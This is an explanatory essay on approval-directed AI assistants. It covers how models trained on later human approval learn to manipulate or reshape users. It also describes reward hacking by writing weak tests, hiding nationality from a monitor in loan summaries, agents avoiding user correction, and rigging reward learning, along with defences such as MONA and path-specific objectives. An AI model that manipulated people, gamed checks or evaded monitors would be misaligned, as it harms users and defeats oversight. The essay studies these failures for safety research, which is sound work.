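Demski then considers a better design, in which the system first learns a model of the physical world by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier marks which states of that world count as bridge-building. Such a system might reject a new video trick for the right reason, since the trick involves no physical bridge.

But people still have to label the original examples. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "what people labelled as building a bridge" therefore fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does, and better where a labeller made a mistake. The hypothesis Demski has in mind covers only the situations that people recorded and labelled for this system, not what they would label under other conditions.

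Negative examples cannot refute this hypothesis. Developers would need an example that people label as a bridge although it is not one. But to teach the system that it is not a bridge, they would have to label it as not a bridge, and the example would then fit the hypothesis.

For Joan's assistant, the intended meaning might be "plans that serve Joan", and the rival might be "plans that end with a high number in the December form". Every label comes from that form, so the rival fits the labels perfectly. If the developers replace the reshaping plan's 9 with a 0, a slightly different rival, "plans that end with a high number in the training record", fits the corrected data perfectly too.

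The replacement is still useful, because it teaches the model to rate similar plans low. But the 0 reflects the developers' view of what Joan would have wanted, so they have changed the target for that example. The developers also have to recognise the plan as manipulation, which is hard when it relies on remarks that an honest adviser might make, such as the doubts about a trip in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

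Demski's argument does not show that a model will learn the rival meaning. When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, training may still favour the intended one because it is simpler or easier for a neural network to represent. One reader of his essay suggested that more human-like concepts might be enough. Demski found that idea appealing but thought developers would have to change how the system gets its feedback.

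Demski himself suggests asking people about invented examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, because the two hypotheses give different answers there. For Joan, the equivalent would be describing someone who ends the year delighted with an assistant that has cut her off from her bank and her family, and asking whether the assistant served that person well. To use this method in general, people would need to understand what the system has learned, and Demski regards explaining that to them as a serious problem of its own.

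He compares the situation with a system that can tamper with its own reward. Developers could punish each kind of tampering as they discover it, but a cleverer system would find kinds they had not punished. If the system instead rates plans with its current, untouched reward function, it has no incentive to tamper and the punishments become unnecessary. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes the corresponding change for people, where the system rates plans by the person's current judgement instead of trying to obtain a high rating from them later.

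### When unaffected people supply the labels

The premise that the target is later approval is the easiest of the three to make false. If the labels come from people who understand what the plan does and haven't been affected by it, the right rating for the reshaping plan is 1. The ensemble's 9 is then an 8-point misrating, which developers can work on with the usual repairs. Joan reads an accurate description of the plan and rates the plan 1, and the next version of the model rates similar plans lower.

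Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective initial reward, because it scores every step as the person would in their starting state. If the model accurately predicts the original Bob's scores, the highest-scoring plan never shows him a conspiracy theory, however many steps ahead the system plans, so greater accuracy now protects him.

The choice of target also affects what a rough model can rule out. Christiano argued in *Act based agents* that even a vague model of people rules out killing the user. A rough model of the Joan of January might also rule out the reshaping plan, since she would reject it outright. A rough model of later approval still rules out murder, because a dead user cannot approve of anything. But the Joan of December approves of the reshaping plan, so even a system with an exact model of her would recommend it.

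Finding reviewers who understand the plan can be harder than finding unaffected ones. Suppose a hired reviewer reads a description that mentions only a monthly digest of news about Joan's bank, and gives the plan a 7. The repairs will then bring the model's rating to 7, the same as the honest plan's. Byrnes warns that inspecting even one plan could be impossible if an AI system states it in terms of its own obscure model of the world. He also estimates that an advanced system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, so designers would have to use a learned substitute for the person.

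The strengthened rater in Christiano's Arbital essay on approval-directed agents has extra computers, assistants and time, and also the benefit of hindsight. The first three would help a rater see what the news digest is for. Hindsight would help too if it means knowing how the plan turned out, because that makes the description more accurate. But if it means having lived through the plan, then Joan's hindsight is her later approval, and the reshaping plan is rated 9 again.

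Real training data may mix the two kinds of label. Suppose a fraction w of the labels for reshaping plans come from people after the plan has acted on them and the rest come from unaffected people. A model that predicts the average label will rate the plan

$$9w + 1(1-w) = 1 + 8w$$

This exceeds the honest plan's 7 when w is above 0.75. If less than 75% of the labels come from changed people, an accurate model will still rate the honest plan higher. The threshold depends on the other plans in the batch. If the honest plan deserves only a 5, equal numbers of changed and unaffected people are enough for a tie.

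Repeated data collection can also turn one target into the other. Having people keep giving judgements while an agent learns, which was the lesson of the Pong experiment, helps against misrating. But when Joan rates next year's plans, she has already spent a year with the assistant. If last year's stories worked, she may approve of a plan that gives the assistant control of her house as well, even though the plan has not begun and she understands it perfectly.

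Carroll and colleagues describe this danger for the objective based on a person's initial state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his scores, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. They call this reward lock-in. The reviewers therefore have to be unaffected by the system's earlier actions as well as by the plan they are rating.

### Rare plans and limited searches

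The first premise is not quite true of uncertainty penalties, because they lower the rating of any plan that the training data supports poorly, even if that rating was right. Plans that reshape the person are probably rare in most training data, so a penalty may block them even when the target is the person's later approval.

An invented example shows how long this protection lasts. Suppose the ensemble's mean rating for the reshaping plan is always 9, which is correct. The variance of the members' ratings is 16 divided by the number of similar plans that have already run. The penalty uses λ = 0.5, and the familiar honest plan has a mean rating of 7 and no variance.

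| Similar plans already run | Variance | Reshaping plan's score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 16 | 1 | 8.5 |

The reshaping plan ties with the honest plan after four similar plans and beats it from the fifth. As long as the variance keeps falling, a larger λ would only delay this, and it would also penalise good plans that are new.

These data can accumulate without anyone running a whole reshaping plan. One user may grow fond of a frightening newsletter, another may stop ringing the bank after the assistant discourages it, and both may rate the assistant highly. A model trained on many thousands of users could combine such cases into an accurate prediction for Joan. A penalty on unfamiliar plans also gives little protection against common ways of influencing people, such as flattery, which occurs in ordinary conversations.

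Developers could freeze the data and forbid anything outside it, much as Dai and colleagues' method does for single responses. That protection would not fade as long as the frozen data contained no successful manipulation, but it would also exclude good new plans.

Limiting the search makes both failures less likely. Suppose that one draft in 10,000 is a reshaping plan that would work on Joan. The chance that a batch contains at least one is 1 per cent for 100 drafts, 63 per cent for 10,000 and nearly 100 per cent for a million. A smaller batch also contains fewer plans that the model greatly overrates. However, Joan misses the good plans that a longer search would have found.

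A more accurate approval model lets the assistant search longer at the same risk of misrating, but it does not reduce the risk of reshaping, because the percentages above depend on how often the generator writes a working plan. If a more capable generator uses what the system knows about Joan to write one working plan in every hundred drafts, a batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. A developer who improves both the generator and the approval model may therefore have to shorten the search to keep the risk of reshaping from rising.

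Another limit is a shorter planning horizon, which Carroll and colleagues consider useful but imperfect. It can remove the incentive to influence people for a distant benefit, but they show that it can also create other incentives to influence them.

### Turner's objection to pursuing an evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem starts before anyone chooses a model or a target, and that developers should not build an agent whose goal is a high evaluation. He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and could change him in one of two ways. "Evaluation-child" would want to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, while "value-child" would want to work hard and behave well.

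At first both boys behave the same. Evaluation-child chooses plans by rating them with a mental model of his mother, which gradually comes to reflect her crush on the gym teacher. Plans that put him near the teacher get slightly higher ratings, so he spends more time there and less on his work. When he becomes much more intelligent, he studies the model. He might find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard makes it return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no use for the symbols, because they do not help him work hard.

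The scribbles are a case of misrating, since they exploit the boy's model without changing his mother. One reader complained that Turner had confused an evaluator out in the world, which the agent's actions can affect, with one inside the agent, which only rates its plans. Turner replied that none of his arguments required an evaluator that the agent could physically affect.

The objection still applies to reshaping, though. A boy who wants his mother's good opinion this evening could charm her, frighten her or wear her down, and with a perfect model of her he could work out which would succeed. On this view, both failures occur because the search selects plans only by their rating. It therefore finds the odd plan, which exploits errors in the approval model, as well as the reshaping plan, which exploits Joan. An assistant that cared about Joan's security, as value-child cares about his work,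 would have no reason to look for either. Switching the target to present approval would not be enough, because the assistant would still be pursuing a rating.

Turner expects a highly intelligent agent with many possible plans to fool the evaluator even if the task is to produce diamonds, plant flowers or play noughts and crosses, so he does not think the difficulty arises from the complexity of human values. He personally estimated a probability of about 95 per cent that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

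Turner thinks that values, unlike evaluators, can be imperfect and still work. Someone who loves sweets has thousands of small habits of thought that lead them to sweets, and losing one would not stop them loving sweets. An error about a single plan is more dangerous in an evaluator, because the agent is searching for exactly that plan. Turner also expects a value-driven agent that can reflect on its own thinking to avoid thoughts likely to fool it. If it wants diamonds, it will predict that fooling itself produces fewer of them.

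Turner's objection still allows many uses of ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not pursuing an evaluation in Turner's sense, because his goal is a good day together. Developers may also use ratings to train an agent. Turner objects when the finished agent's main or only goal is a high rating.

### The replies to Turner

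Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that an agent that searches for high evaluations may find plans that the evaluator overrates. But he asked how value-child got his values, since the mother might instead have produced an "almost-value-child", who values difficult things that require hard work. That boy would keep enrolling in harder courses, and his grades would keep falling.

Shah's second example was about training. Suppose developers reward an agent for making diamonds, and one day it puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If they mistake the picture for diamonds and reward the agent, they teach it to value pictures. They therefore need a good evaluator during training, whichever kind of agent they want. Shah added that the evaluator need not be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its errors, and that it could examine the reasoning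 that produced a plan as well as the plan itself.

Turner and Shah also disagreed about where the line between the two kinds of agent lies. Turner wrote a short program to illustrate an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five changes at a time, and keeps a change if the agent's "diamond shard", the part that values diamonds, scores its predicted consequences higher. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary search for plans with a high score. Turner answered that his agent did not ultimately want a high score, but later said he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

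Shah's criticism is persuasive when applied to the program. If the diamond shard overrates some plan and the generator suggests it, the program will keep it, whatever the agent "wants". The difference Turner cares about must lie in how the agent generates suggestions, and the program leaves that to a learned model.

Other readers questioned whether value-driven agents avoid such mistakes. One imagined that value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and dies when a friend operates on him. Turner agreed this could happen, but said the boy had made a mistake without looking for one. Another reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that people are driven by values and still regularly talk themselves into cults and harmful ideologies. An AI system as capable as a society might have to consider as many ideas, and so might encounter dangerous ones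 as often. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed, but he maintained that an agent that seeks out errors is much worse off.

Shah's question about training is especially hard to avoid for the reshaping plan. Joan's developers cannot write down what her financial security consists of, so they would have to use examples and rewards to train the assistant to care about it. If the rewards are her December ratings, training will reward the assistant for frightening her. An agent trained this way might come to value her dependence without ever pursuing a rating.

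The simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues support this. The finished chatbot picked out the vulnerable users without having to search over an approval model during conversations. The experiment cannot show what the chatbot was pursuing, if anything, but it does show that training on approval can produce manipulation even if developers build no explicit plan search. Turner's remedy therefore also needs training to use judgements from people whom the system has not changed, or some other signal that does not reward changing them.

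His objection still matters for systems like Joan's assistant, which are designed to pursue an evaluation. Even with a flawless model of Joan's present approval, the developers would depend on that model being right about every plan the search might consider. An assistant with reasonably good values that wrote three sensible drafts would depend much less on the model's accuracy. Turner and Shah disagree about whether anyone can reliably train such an assistant, and Shah thought it unclear which approach would turn out better.

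### Whether trained agents pursue their reward

Turner also disputed Demski's account of wireheading, in which an agent tries to maximise its reward signal or the human judgement behind it. He thought this misunderstood reinforcement learning. In his view, reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training, much as a chisel shapes wood, and the trained agent need not want reward. He was confident that skilful training on human feedback could instil good values directly.

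Demski agreed that a reinforcement learner is not by definition a reward seeker, and based his case on the labelling argument. An accurate model of whatever process supplies the feedback will predict the feedback at least as well as any other model of similar quality. So no feedback can count specifically against an agent that has made that process its goal. For example, developers might reward the agent for leaving its reward circuitry alone, but it could still manipulate the people who give the rewards.

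Turner replied that the order of training could matter. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about how people train it. By the time it learns about the training process, its values may already produce rewarded behaviour, which would leave little for further training to reinforce. The agent might then never develop a goal of controlling the feedback.

Demski doubted this, though with low confidence. According to one theory of large neural networks, training changes the weights so little that the network responds to each example about the same way whenever it arrives. All the hypotheses are in effect present from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference. Demski thought the theory might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner answered that the argument proves too much, because if an agent that values diamonds learned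 about its training and then switched off all further learning, later feedback could not change its goal. Demski still thought the effects of order were worth studying, since developers might be able to lock in good values early.

Their disagreement matters for assistants that learn their behaviour from ratings. If Turner is right, early training in honest advice might protect Joan even if her later ratings reward manipulation. The disagreement does not affect an assistant that explicitly selects plans by predicted later approval, because its designers have made approval the criterion.

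The chatbot of Williams and colleagues is weak evidence against that hope, because it learned harmful behaviour despite its earlier training to refuse harmful requests. But a small model's habit of refusing may be much shallower than the values Turner has in mind. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same examples, one with all the honest advice first and the examples that reward manipulation afterwards, and the other with everything in random order. If the first copy manipulated users much less often, that would support Turner's claim about order.

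## Rating plans by the person as they are now

Designers who keep a search over ratings can still choose whose rating the model predicts. The main proposal against plans that reshape the person is to use the person's judgement as it stands before any plan has run. It grew out of work on a simpler problem, in which an agent tampers with its own reward.

### From the reward function to the person

Suppose software scores an agent on the bridges it builds. One kind of agent learns to predict the software's output and picks plans that lead to a high score. If it could rewrite the software to always output the maximum, it would do so, correctly predicting a high score. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes an alternative, the observation-utility agent, which uses the software to score imagined futures. When this agent considers rewriting the software, it scores the resulting future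 with the current version, so a future without bridges scores badly whatever the rewritten version would output. The agent can also be uncertain about its utility function and learn more about it.

Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls this the "easy problem of wireheading". The "hard problem" arises when the agent is supposed to do what a human likes. Someone then has to define a measure of how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate that measure. For example, an observation-utility agent whose utility function is "Joan's rating in December" would manipulate Joan rather than change its own code.

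Demski describes approval-directed agents, which Christiano proposed in the 2010s, as a way around the hard problem. Byrnes restates the parallel in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Having the current human score plans should prevent manipulation, just as scoring them with the current function prevents tampering, because someone who has not been brainwashed will generally dislike a plan to brainwash them.

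For Joan's assistant, this means changing the prediction target from A_later to A_now, so that a perfect model selects the honest plan.

### Alex and the man he admires

Byrnes thinks that human pride sometimes works this way. He imagines Alex, who greatly admires an honest man called Hugh (the name Christiano also used). Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it before being deceived, and that makes the plan unattractive.

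According to Byrnes, a hypothesised innate drive called "Approval Reward" gives Alex a pleasant feeling when he thinks of himself as honest. Byrnes allows that other motives may outweigh this feeling and that Alex may trick Hugh anyway. The example is meant to show that a powerful general intelligence can be motivated this way in practice, and a few people who sometimes act this way are enough to show that.

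The example is much weaker evidence that the arrangement is reliable. Alex thinks of a handful of ways to impress Hugh, whereas a plan search might try a million and keep the one that the imagined Hugh likes best. The imagined Hugh can also be wrong. Byrnes notes that the motive depends on what Alex believes Hugh values, which may differ from what the real Hugh values. One commenter on the essay objected that if imagined approval departs from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such motives work and had no plan for building safe AI. In the essay, he answers "I don't know!" to his own question of whether the example leads to such a plan.

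### Removing the incentive to influence

Several formal designs apply the same idea. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call it current-reward-function optimization, which means the agent scores future states with the reward function it has now. They suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code.

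The design has two variants. In one, the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later choices, which gives it a reason to protect the current one. In their example, an agent that gets reward for rocks avoids the user, who might change its reward function, and keeps gathering rocks. An assistant like this might avoid Joan when she wanted to correct it. The other variant plans as if its current reward function will keep guiding its choices, so protecting that function adds nothing to a plan's score.

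In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the approach to any part of the world that designers don't want the agent to use as a means. They call such a part "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

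Let S stand for Joan's accounts and Z for her opinions. To score an action a, the designers calculate what the accounts would be if the assistant took that action but her opinions developed as they would under some default action ā:

$$\text{score}(a) = U\big(S(a, Z_{\bar a}),\; Z_{\bar a}\big)$$

Paying off the loan still earns credit because it changes S. Frightening Joan earns none, because the formula replaces her frightened opinions with the ones she would have had otherwise. The designers can estimate those by simulating a trusted default policy, by using what they know about how opinions usually drift, or by freezing her opinions at their starting point, which is the closest of the three to using present approval.

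In a small demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the short path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for another reason, it takes the short path.

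So the method removes the reason to push people but doesn't prevent every effect on them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this difference with a simulated recommender system, in which users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed the same topics more often.

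The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives use as a mallet. They think political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions, but concede that stability is hard to prove. The method would permit side effects such as Joan gradually giving up checking her statements because the assistant is always right.

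### Learning what the person wants without steering the answer

An assistant that keeps learning Joan's wishes as it works can also make its job easier by influencing what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong examined when agents have a motive to do this and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues defined two properties that would prevent it.

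A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. It is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can change this so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the program can expect more reward if it makes the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

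Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact.

Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a grid on which the agent loses 0.1 points with each move and the father stands nearer than the mother. They took the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked.

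| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second case, the agent knows what both parents would say and avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. It estimates its reward at 4.9. Similarly, Joan's assistant might never mention a plan to sell her shares if it expected her to refuse.

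The counterfactual agent follows a general recipe, which the researchers explain with an example about an envelope. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward described on a note that will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own note, but doing so won't help if the instruction refers to the note that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on. For Joan, the corresponding target is the rating she would have given in December if the assistant had never run.

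Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with retraining the model on Joan's refusals, since each refusal also gives the assistant a chance to influence the next one. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to correct.

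### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method that needs no model of how a person's opinions would have developed. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

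The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. If the assistant writes Joan an alarming letter in January, her contentment in December adds nothing to the reward for that letter. A MONA agent provably has no incentive to control later states or later rewards.

MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious code, and a monitor scans for it. Ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the monitor misses it. Under MONA, the agent would learn to do this only if compression itself looked useful to the overseer, which it doesn't.

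Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that bad programs could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had first told the model that it was a bad programmer, which they believe affected its learning in subtle ways.

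In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. The monitor detected almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's barely changed and stayed near the best score possible without nationality.

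The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block, then scored by pushing both into the hole. With accurate approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single block, as intended. With noisy approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but with some settings it still did so without blocking the camera.

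In a further test, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast in the loan task with the actual result of a decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The trained model soon learned to put nationality back into its summaries, because that influenced the frozen copy. The researchers conclude that approval must depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences.

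Liang and colleagues did the opposite to help shoppers, training a chatbot on feedback given after a simulation of the purchase. The two results are compatible. Hindsight exposes a false claim about a television, but it also rewards any strategy that leaves the customer satisfied, including one that changes the customer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prefer foresight, combined with other methods for catching false claims.

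None of the experiments included a person who could change. The simple tests and the slanted summaries are early actions that make a later step score well, which is also how a reshaping plan works. The results are therefore relevant to Joan, but they do not measure how well the method would protect her.

### The first failure returns

All these designs need Joan's judgement of each plan, but she has heard of almost none of the plans the assistant considers, so the approval model has to supply the missing judgements. Demski lists trust in this learned model as one of the two main open problems for approval-directed agents, and Byrnes asks what happens when the model's judgements differ from the person's.

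Consider what one wrong rating does to the three plans.

| Plan | Present approval | Perfect model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Odd | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reshaping | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The flawed model might have learned from Joan's comparisons that she likes regular news and less paperwork. The reshaping plan offers both, and her training examples included nothing like its campaign of fear. So the search selects the plan, and Joan suffers the same harm as she would have under the old target.

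But the 8 is now a misrating of 7 points, so the usual ways of correcting misratings apply. If three other models of her present approval rate the reshaping plan 2, 1 and 1, the mean of all four ratings is 3 and the honest plan ranks higher. Greater accuracy also helps now, whereas before it did harm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the reshaping plan outranks the honest one changes as follows.

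| Standard deviation of errors | Target: later approval | Target: present approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 2% |
| 1 | 92% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | practically 0% |

These percentages are for a single reshaping plan. If the search includes 10,000 of them, each with a correct rating of 1, the highest-rated should score about 1 + 3.9s, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. That exceeds the honest plan's 7 when s is above about 1.5, or above about 1.2 if there are a million such plans. Errors that all the models share would make this worse, and an ensemble would not reveal them.

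The exchange still seems worth making, because Joan can now stop either failure by reading the winning plan in January and objecting to it.

But reading a plan can also change Joan. If the assistant's training rewards it for the ratings she gives its proposals, it could open each one with two pages about failing banks, and she would already be frightened when she rated the plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this incentive in place, because an agent can still gain by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. They reply that manipulation within a single step is often easier to detect and prevent than a strategy spread over many steps. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it requires designers to keep each step small enough for people to judge accurately. It would also help if someone with nothing to gain from Joan's approval wrote the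 description of the plan.

### When the present person's verdict is a bad guide

Present approval has other costs, which remain even if the model predicts it perfectly. Carroll and colleagues examine them with their model of people whose reward functions can change. Their initial reward objective scores every step by the person's starting state θ₀:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

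One problem with this approach is that it can lock in a person's current preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob were locked in as a conspiracy theorist and happened to recover, the best policy by this standard would be to turn him back into one. Retraining from time to time may not help, because a locked-in person can keep asking for the same treatment.

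The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid this. It scores each step by the states the person would probably have been in without the system:

$$U_{\text{natural}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \text{no system})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose Joan dislikes the bank and rates any dealings with it at 2, but without the assistant she would have a 60 per cent chance of forgiving it by June and rating them at 8. The natural-shift score for June is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, while the initial objective would still give 2. The natural-shift score allows for her changing her mind in the ordinary way, but it gives no credit for helping her think better than she would have on her own, which can be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapist. It also requires an estimate of how her views would have changed over the year without the assistant.

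A plan can also change the person by giving them what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that optimizes the initial objective would still make him a poet and keep him one.

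Nobody has misrated anything here. On Joan's scale, Derek might give the plan a 9 beforehand and a 1 afterwards. That is an approval shift of −8, the reverse of the shift in the reshaping plan. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences itself, which is a side effect of the life he asked for, so scoring plans by his current preferences does not protect him.

Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding any policy that makes a person's reward function develop differently than it would without the system. That would spare Derek, but in most of their examples the only policy left is to do nothing. They doubt that any single definition of the best policy will work for people who change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people who lack such a definition help one another in ways they find acceptable.

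Short planning horizons have their own drawback. The myopic objective scores only the next step, which removes any gain from distant effects on the person but still rewards clickbait, because clickbait gets a high rating at once. Suppose Joan rates an ordinary report 6 and an alarming headline 8, and each alarming headline lowers her rating of whatever she receives the next day by 3. An assistant that looks one day ahead sends an alarming headline every morning, because even after the previous day's headline she rates another one 5 and an ordinary report only 3. Over thirty days it gets 153 points, while ordinary reports would have got 180. If it looked two days ahead and replanned each morning, it would send the ordinary report every time.

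According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. MONA offers another way to avoid it, because its overseer can foresee that the headlines will lose their appeal and rate them low in advance. This works only if the approval is a considered forecast. If the approval is just a click, MONA is as short-sighted as any other myopic system.

The last difficulty is that Joan may have no opinion worth predicting. Byrnes imagines an AI system that, while inventing nanotechnology, considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A model of the current supervisor cannot usefully rate that plan, because the supervisor has no idea what it means. This relates to Demski's other open problem, how approval-directed systems can compete with systems that plan ahead for themselves.

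Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept part of this loss. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first took for a blunder. MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They argue that MONA can still exceed human performance, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider the risks too limited to justify the loss.

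An overseer can also get help, for example from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how well an action will turn out. This lets the overseer judge plans they could not judge alone, but the researchers warn that it can make approval depend on the outcome again. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet that the decision would score well, with no reason to mention why. The overseer would then approve the summary, and the model would learn to hide nationality again.

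A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested rewarding the AI system for explanations that a simulated human understands, and having that human reject any plan they still don't understand. For Joan, this would rule out some good investments along with the bad ones. It would also reward the system for convincing her, so someone would have to check that its explanations were accurate.

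## Which changes in a person discredit their later approval

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the case of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Eventually she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. They use this case because the assistant cannot follow both requests. Refusing would override what she now plainly says she wants, while ordering the food would ignore her earlier request in the situation she made it for.

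The size of a shift in approval does not help us tell whether the change that caused it discredits the later approval. Alice's rating of the meal could rise from 2 to 9 because her doctor gave her the all-clear, because she had a bad day, or because the assistant had spent months soothing her worries. Education, therapy and good advice also lead people to approve of things they would once have turned down, and are often meant to.

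### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that the system could bring about. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give the policy π, with Θ again the set of states the person can reach. The problem is ambiguous when there is no policy π such that

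$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta$$

The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous because the original Bob would want the system never to show them, while the influenced Bob would want it always to show them. A problem is unambiguous if every version of the person agrees on the best policy, even if they disagree about how good that policy is.

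Most readers side with the original Bob. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and now scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants to be nudged even on evenings when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

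Diana's scores are exactly the same as Bob's, and the actions change her state in the same way as they change his. But many people would now side with the influenced person, on the grounds that energetic Diana is closer to who she wants to be. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if original Bob and energetic Diana are the right judges, a system that might face either problem, and has only the scores and the effects of its actions, will get one of them wrong. It must treat the two alike, whatever formula it applies to the scores.

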